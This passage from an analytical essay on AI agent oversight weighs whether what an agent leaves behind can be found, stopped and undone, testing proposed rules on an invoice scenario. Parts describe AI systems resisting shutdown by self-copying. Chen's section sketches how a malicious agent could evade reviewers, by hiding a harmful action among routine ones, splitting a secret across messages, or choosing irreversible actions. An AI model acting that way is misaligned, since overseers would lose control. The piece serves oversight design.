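Most proposals to stop AI systems copying themselves would prohibit it only when humans have not authorized it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed in Beijing in 2024, would bar any AI system from copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives the example of a ban on systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI must not do.

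This wording would allow a copy that somebody approved and then lost track of, although it fails the find clause. It would forbid an unapproved copy even if the company could see it and delete it at once. That strictness is reasonable because a copy may make further copies before anybody acts, much as the 23:00 job does its harm before the office opens.

Removability appears mainly in proposals about shutting AI systems down. The *Global Call* gives another example, a ban on developing systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) requires powerful systems to have an off switch and rules out designs that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown", whether or not a person approves. After the attack on Hugging Face, US lawmakers introduced a bill that would require companies to always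 have a way to switch off their models quickly. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models might resist by copying themselves across the internet. A company can't switch off copies it can't find, so a rule that systems must be removable also needs to require that their copies can be found.

Two texts come close to combining the clauses. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), a declaration from a meeting at the Vatican, opposes fully automated self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". An amendment that the US House Rules Committee (2026) published in June lists serious effects that AI might have, including disrupting critical infrastructure and substantially reducing the ability of people with the relevant authority to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain, restrict access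 to, disable, or terminate" the AI.

Both of these concern control of the AI system itself, so they would not cover a customer record, a sent email, or a scheduled job that keeps running after the system has stopped. Other proposals use neither clause. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. None of these proposals requires that the principal be able to find and remove what an agent leaves behind.

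### Limiting the undo clause to what can still act

One repair is to require an undo only for artifacts that can still act. The principal would need to be able to find everything the agent left behind and revoke every job, key and helper, but would not need a way to take back an email.

Under this repair, the contract email would pass, but so would the email that revealed a customer's debts. Deleting the only copy of an archive would also pass, because it leaves behind nothing that can act. The repair exempts exactly the actions that nobody can take back from the undo clause, so it needs some check before the agent takes them.

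"Can still act" is also hard to define. A customer's balance does nothing by itself, but if the ordering system reads it every hour and blocks deliveries to anyone who owes too much, a wrong balance can cause new harm every hour. A more workable rule would count an artifact as able to act if it runs, grants access, or will be read by a program that acts on the result without a person checking. The 200 changed records would count under this rule. A contract in a customer's inbox normally would not, though it might if the customer has an AI agent that handles incoming mail.

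### Approval before irreversible steps

A second repair is to have a person approve an irreversible step before the agent takes it. Michael Chen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes a layer of software between an agent and every outside service it uses. The layer sorts actions into three tiers:

- Green actions, such as reading a file or looking up someone's calendar, go through immediately.
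- Yellow actions, such as sending a message to a colleague, wait in a queue. An email becomes a draft and a meeting becomes a tentative entry until somebody reviews the batch.
- Red actions, such as making a purchase, deleting data that has no earlier version, or changing who has access, wait for a person to approve each one explicitly.

In Chen's example, a recruiting agent reads 15 emails, drafts 8 replies, creates 3 tentative interviews, stages changes to 5 candidates' records and writes a summary for the hiring manager. The reviewer receives 17 yellow actions and one red action, the deletion of a withdrawn candidate's file. Chen estimates that reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take 3 to 5 minutes, and elsewhere gives 2 to 5 minutes for 20 routine actions. These rough guesses assume a screen that highlights what has changed.

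At 2 to 5 minutes per 20 actions, the invoice company would need 3 to 7.5 minutes to review its 30 emails. Reviewing the 200 record changes one by one would take another 20 to 50 minutes, but if the agent added the same late fee to every balance, a manager could approve the rule once. A manager who knew that the company had abolished the fee would probably reject it after seeing the first record. The misdirected email would be harder to catch, because a reviewer would have 6 to 15 seconds per email, unless the screen showed the customer's name next to the address.

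The tiers are not always easy to apply. Chen puts messages to people outside the organisation in the red tier, but in the recruiting example, replies to outside candidates are yellow. If the company followed the red rule, it would have to approve each of the 30 emails separately.

Reviewers also get tired. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore frequent warnings and tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. OpenAI makes a similar point about scopes so narrow that users confirm everything out of habit. Chen adds that a malicious agent could submit many harmless actions until approval became routine, then slip a harmful one into a large batch. It could also send three messages that reveal a secret only when read together.

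Chen sets out a simple calculation of how much reversibility adds to monitoring. If a monitor catches a harmful action with probability *p*, and a share *r* of actions is reversible, the naive chance of lasting harm is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, this is 0.02. But an agent that wants to do lasting harm will choose an irreversible action, which raises the chance to 1 − *p*, or 0.1. Chen replies that having fewer irreversible actions gives the agent fewer options and makes the remaining ones easier to watch, but says this still has to be shown.

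Waiting for approval can also cause problems. An email that the agent writes at 14:00 may not leave until a reviewer approves it at 15:00, which is too slow for an emergency. If the agent believes it has already sent the email, it may write a follow-up that arrives first. Approval also does not help once information has leaked, or once an action in somebody else's system has set off others. In these cases, Chen recommends controls on what the agent can access.

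### Limits on time, cost and residue

The revocability test gives a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't measure how difficult an action is to undo or how completely it can be undone. Chen gives the example of withdrawing a job offer, which is reversible in a narrow technical sense but very costly in practice. A third repair replaces "can undo" with "can undo within this time, at this cost, and with no more than this residue".

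Time has to include the delay before anybody notices a problem. An artifact that can act is safe in this respect only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm).

All three are measured from when the agent leaves the artifact behind, except the time to stop it, which is measured from when somebody notices. The agent scheduled the 23:00 job at 22:30, so the harm came after half an hour, but the company needed 10.5 hours to notice the mistake. A limit on time therefore rejects this job, which all five criteria accepted. If the agent had set the first run for noon the next day, the harm would have come after 13.5 hours, and the company would have had three hours left to stop the job.

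A limit on cost has to apply to the whole night as well as to each item. If the company allowed $5 to repair each artifact, 233 artifacts could cost it $1,165. Residue is harder to measure because some of it has no obvious price. A company could prohibit some kinds, such as showing one customer's data to another, and cap others, such as the number of customers who receive a correction.

The weak point of this repair is that a company could choose limits loose enough for its agent to pass, such as a month and $100,000. The limits mean more if someone other than the agent's operator sets them, and if they are set before the agent starts work.

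### The repaired test applied to the invoice case

Together the three repairs give a test with three clauses. An artifact is supervised if

1. the principal can find it, or can control the place or permission that confines it, such as a folder that empties every week;
2. the principal can stop it before it does harm beyond the limits, if it can still act; and
3. the principal can reverse or compensate for its effects within the limits, or a person approved the step beforehand with its permanence in view.

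The contract email now passes because the manager ordered it, and the temporary file passes if its folder empties itself. The 23:00 job fails. The directory entry passes if the directory's operator has promised to delete entries quickly enough, or if a person approved the listing knowing that it might be permanent. These cases shaped the clauses, so they are weak evidence for the clauses.

The invoice case is a somewhat better check. Suppose the company's limits are 24 hours and $500 for the whole night, with no disclosure of one customer's data to another. Nobody approved any of the agent's individual steps, and the office opens at 09:00.

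| Item | Original test | Repaired test | Reason for the new verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | passes | fails | It exports the wrong balances at 02:00, seven hours before anybody can notice |
| Access key | passes | passes if only the job can use it | Otherwise anybody with a copy could read the customer database overnight |
| 200 changed records | pass | pass | One rule repairs 195, and a person can settle the other 5 within the day |
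| 30 emails | 29 pass, 1 fails | 29 pass, 1 fails | Corrections and $80 in refunds are within the limits, but the misdirected email disclosed a customer's debts |
| Data feed | unclear | fails unless the lender has agreed to correct its copy within a day | The company can stop the feed but can't change the lender's copy |

The company could fix most of this before the agent starts. It could delay the job's first run until the following night, restrict the key to the job, and get the lender to agree to accept corrections. The original test gives no reason to do the first two, since the job and the key already pass.

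If a manager had looked at the misdirected email and approved it without noticing the wrong address, the email would pass the third clause, although the harm to the customer would be the same. Approval means a person had the chance to stop the email, but it is a poor substitute for showing them what they need to see.

### Objections to easy undo

Chan and colleagues support rollbacks, but they raise several problems with them that also apply to a rule that favours easy undo.

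One problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences of a mistake. If an agent's errors are easy to reverse, its developer has less reason to build good oversight, and its user has less reason to watch it. For example, if a bank reverses every mistaken payment for free, a user who checked ten payments a day may stop checking, leaving the bank to cover the losses. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users as insurers do, through a premium, a fixed amount per claim, or a share of each loss. With a fixed charge of $50 per claim, a user whose agent made four bad payments in a month would pay $200 that month. The researchers also ask whether access to rollbacks could depend on how reliable the agent is.

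The invoice company is less exposed to this problem because it pays its own refunds. The incentive weakens when the undo takes other people's time, as when the lender must recalculate 200 credit limits. The cost limit should therefore include the time and money that customers and partners spend on the undo. Otherwise, an agent could pass the test by leaving the work to them.

Another objection is that merchants need sales to be final. If buyers' agents cancel orders at widely varying rates, a shop can't predict demand. It can plan for about 50 cancellations a day, but not for 10 on Monday and 300 on Tuesday. Chan and colleagues accept that merchants may resist, and suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, as US law does by letting people dispute fraudulent credit card payments. They also suggest that two users could agree in advance to reverse a deal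 if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other.

The repaired test also answers part of this objection. It allows a purchase to be final if the principal can compensate for it within the limits or approves it first. A buyer could cancel free for 24 hours and for a fee after that, and the shop would know from the start when a sale became final. Checking whether a cancellation is justified would still take labour, and some buyers might blame their agent for a purchase they simply regret.

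The last objection is that some harm cannot be undone. Chan and colleagues give the example of physical harm caused by an agent that controls a robot, where prevention or compensation may be more appropriate than trying to reverse it. The repaired test sends such actions to a person for approval, which works only if the person can foresee the harm. Someone might approve moving a heavy shelf without knowing that a colleague was behind it. For actions like this, a company may have to keep the robot away from people or forbid the task.

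### Who may undo what others rely on

All of this treats the principal's ability to undo as a good thing, but the people affected may disagree. The company may be able to withdraw a discount with one command long after the customer has budgeted around it, and under the test that ability counts in the discount's favour.

It helps to separate revoking from reversing. The company should nearly always be able to stop its own agent's job or delete its own key, because nobody else should depend on the agent keeping its power to act. People may still depend on the results, though. If the lender uses the nightly feed to set credit limits, the company can give a week's notice before ending the feed, and stop it immediately only if it is doing harm. Reversing what others have already received is a stronger step. In Chandra and colleagues' system for repairing web services, each service decided for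 itself whether to accept a repair. The same principle would let the company restore its own records at once but leave the lender to decide whether to change its copy, subject to any agreement between them and any legal duty to correct the data.

There may also be more than one principal. If a hotel's assistant books a room for a guest, either the hotel or the guest can cancel it, but by then the guest may have bought a plane ticket and the hotel may have turned another guest away. Either side's right to cancel then needs the terms of an ordinary booking, such as a date after which cancelling costs money.

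Some things should be revocable even when others rely on them. Chan and colleagues describe malicious text that spreads from agent to agent, and suggest that the administrators of the channels it travels through, who are neither senders nor recipients, could unsend it or take it down. PyPI is in a similar position when it removes a malicious package that developers have already built into their software. Some of their programs will stop working, but waiting for the developers' consent would let the package infect more machines.

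In less urgent cases, anyone who wants to reverse a change needs to know who depends on it. Besides listing each artifact and how to undo it, the company's inventory would therefore have to record who uses it and how much notice they should get.
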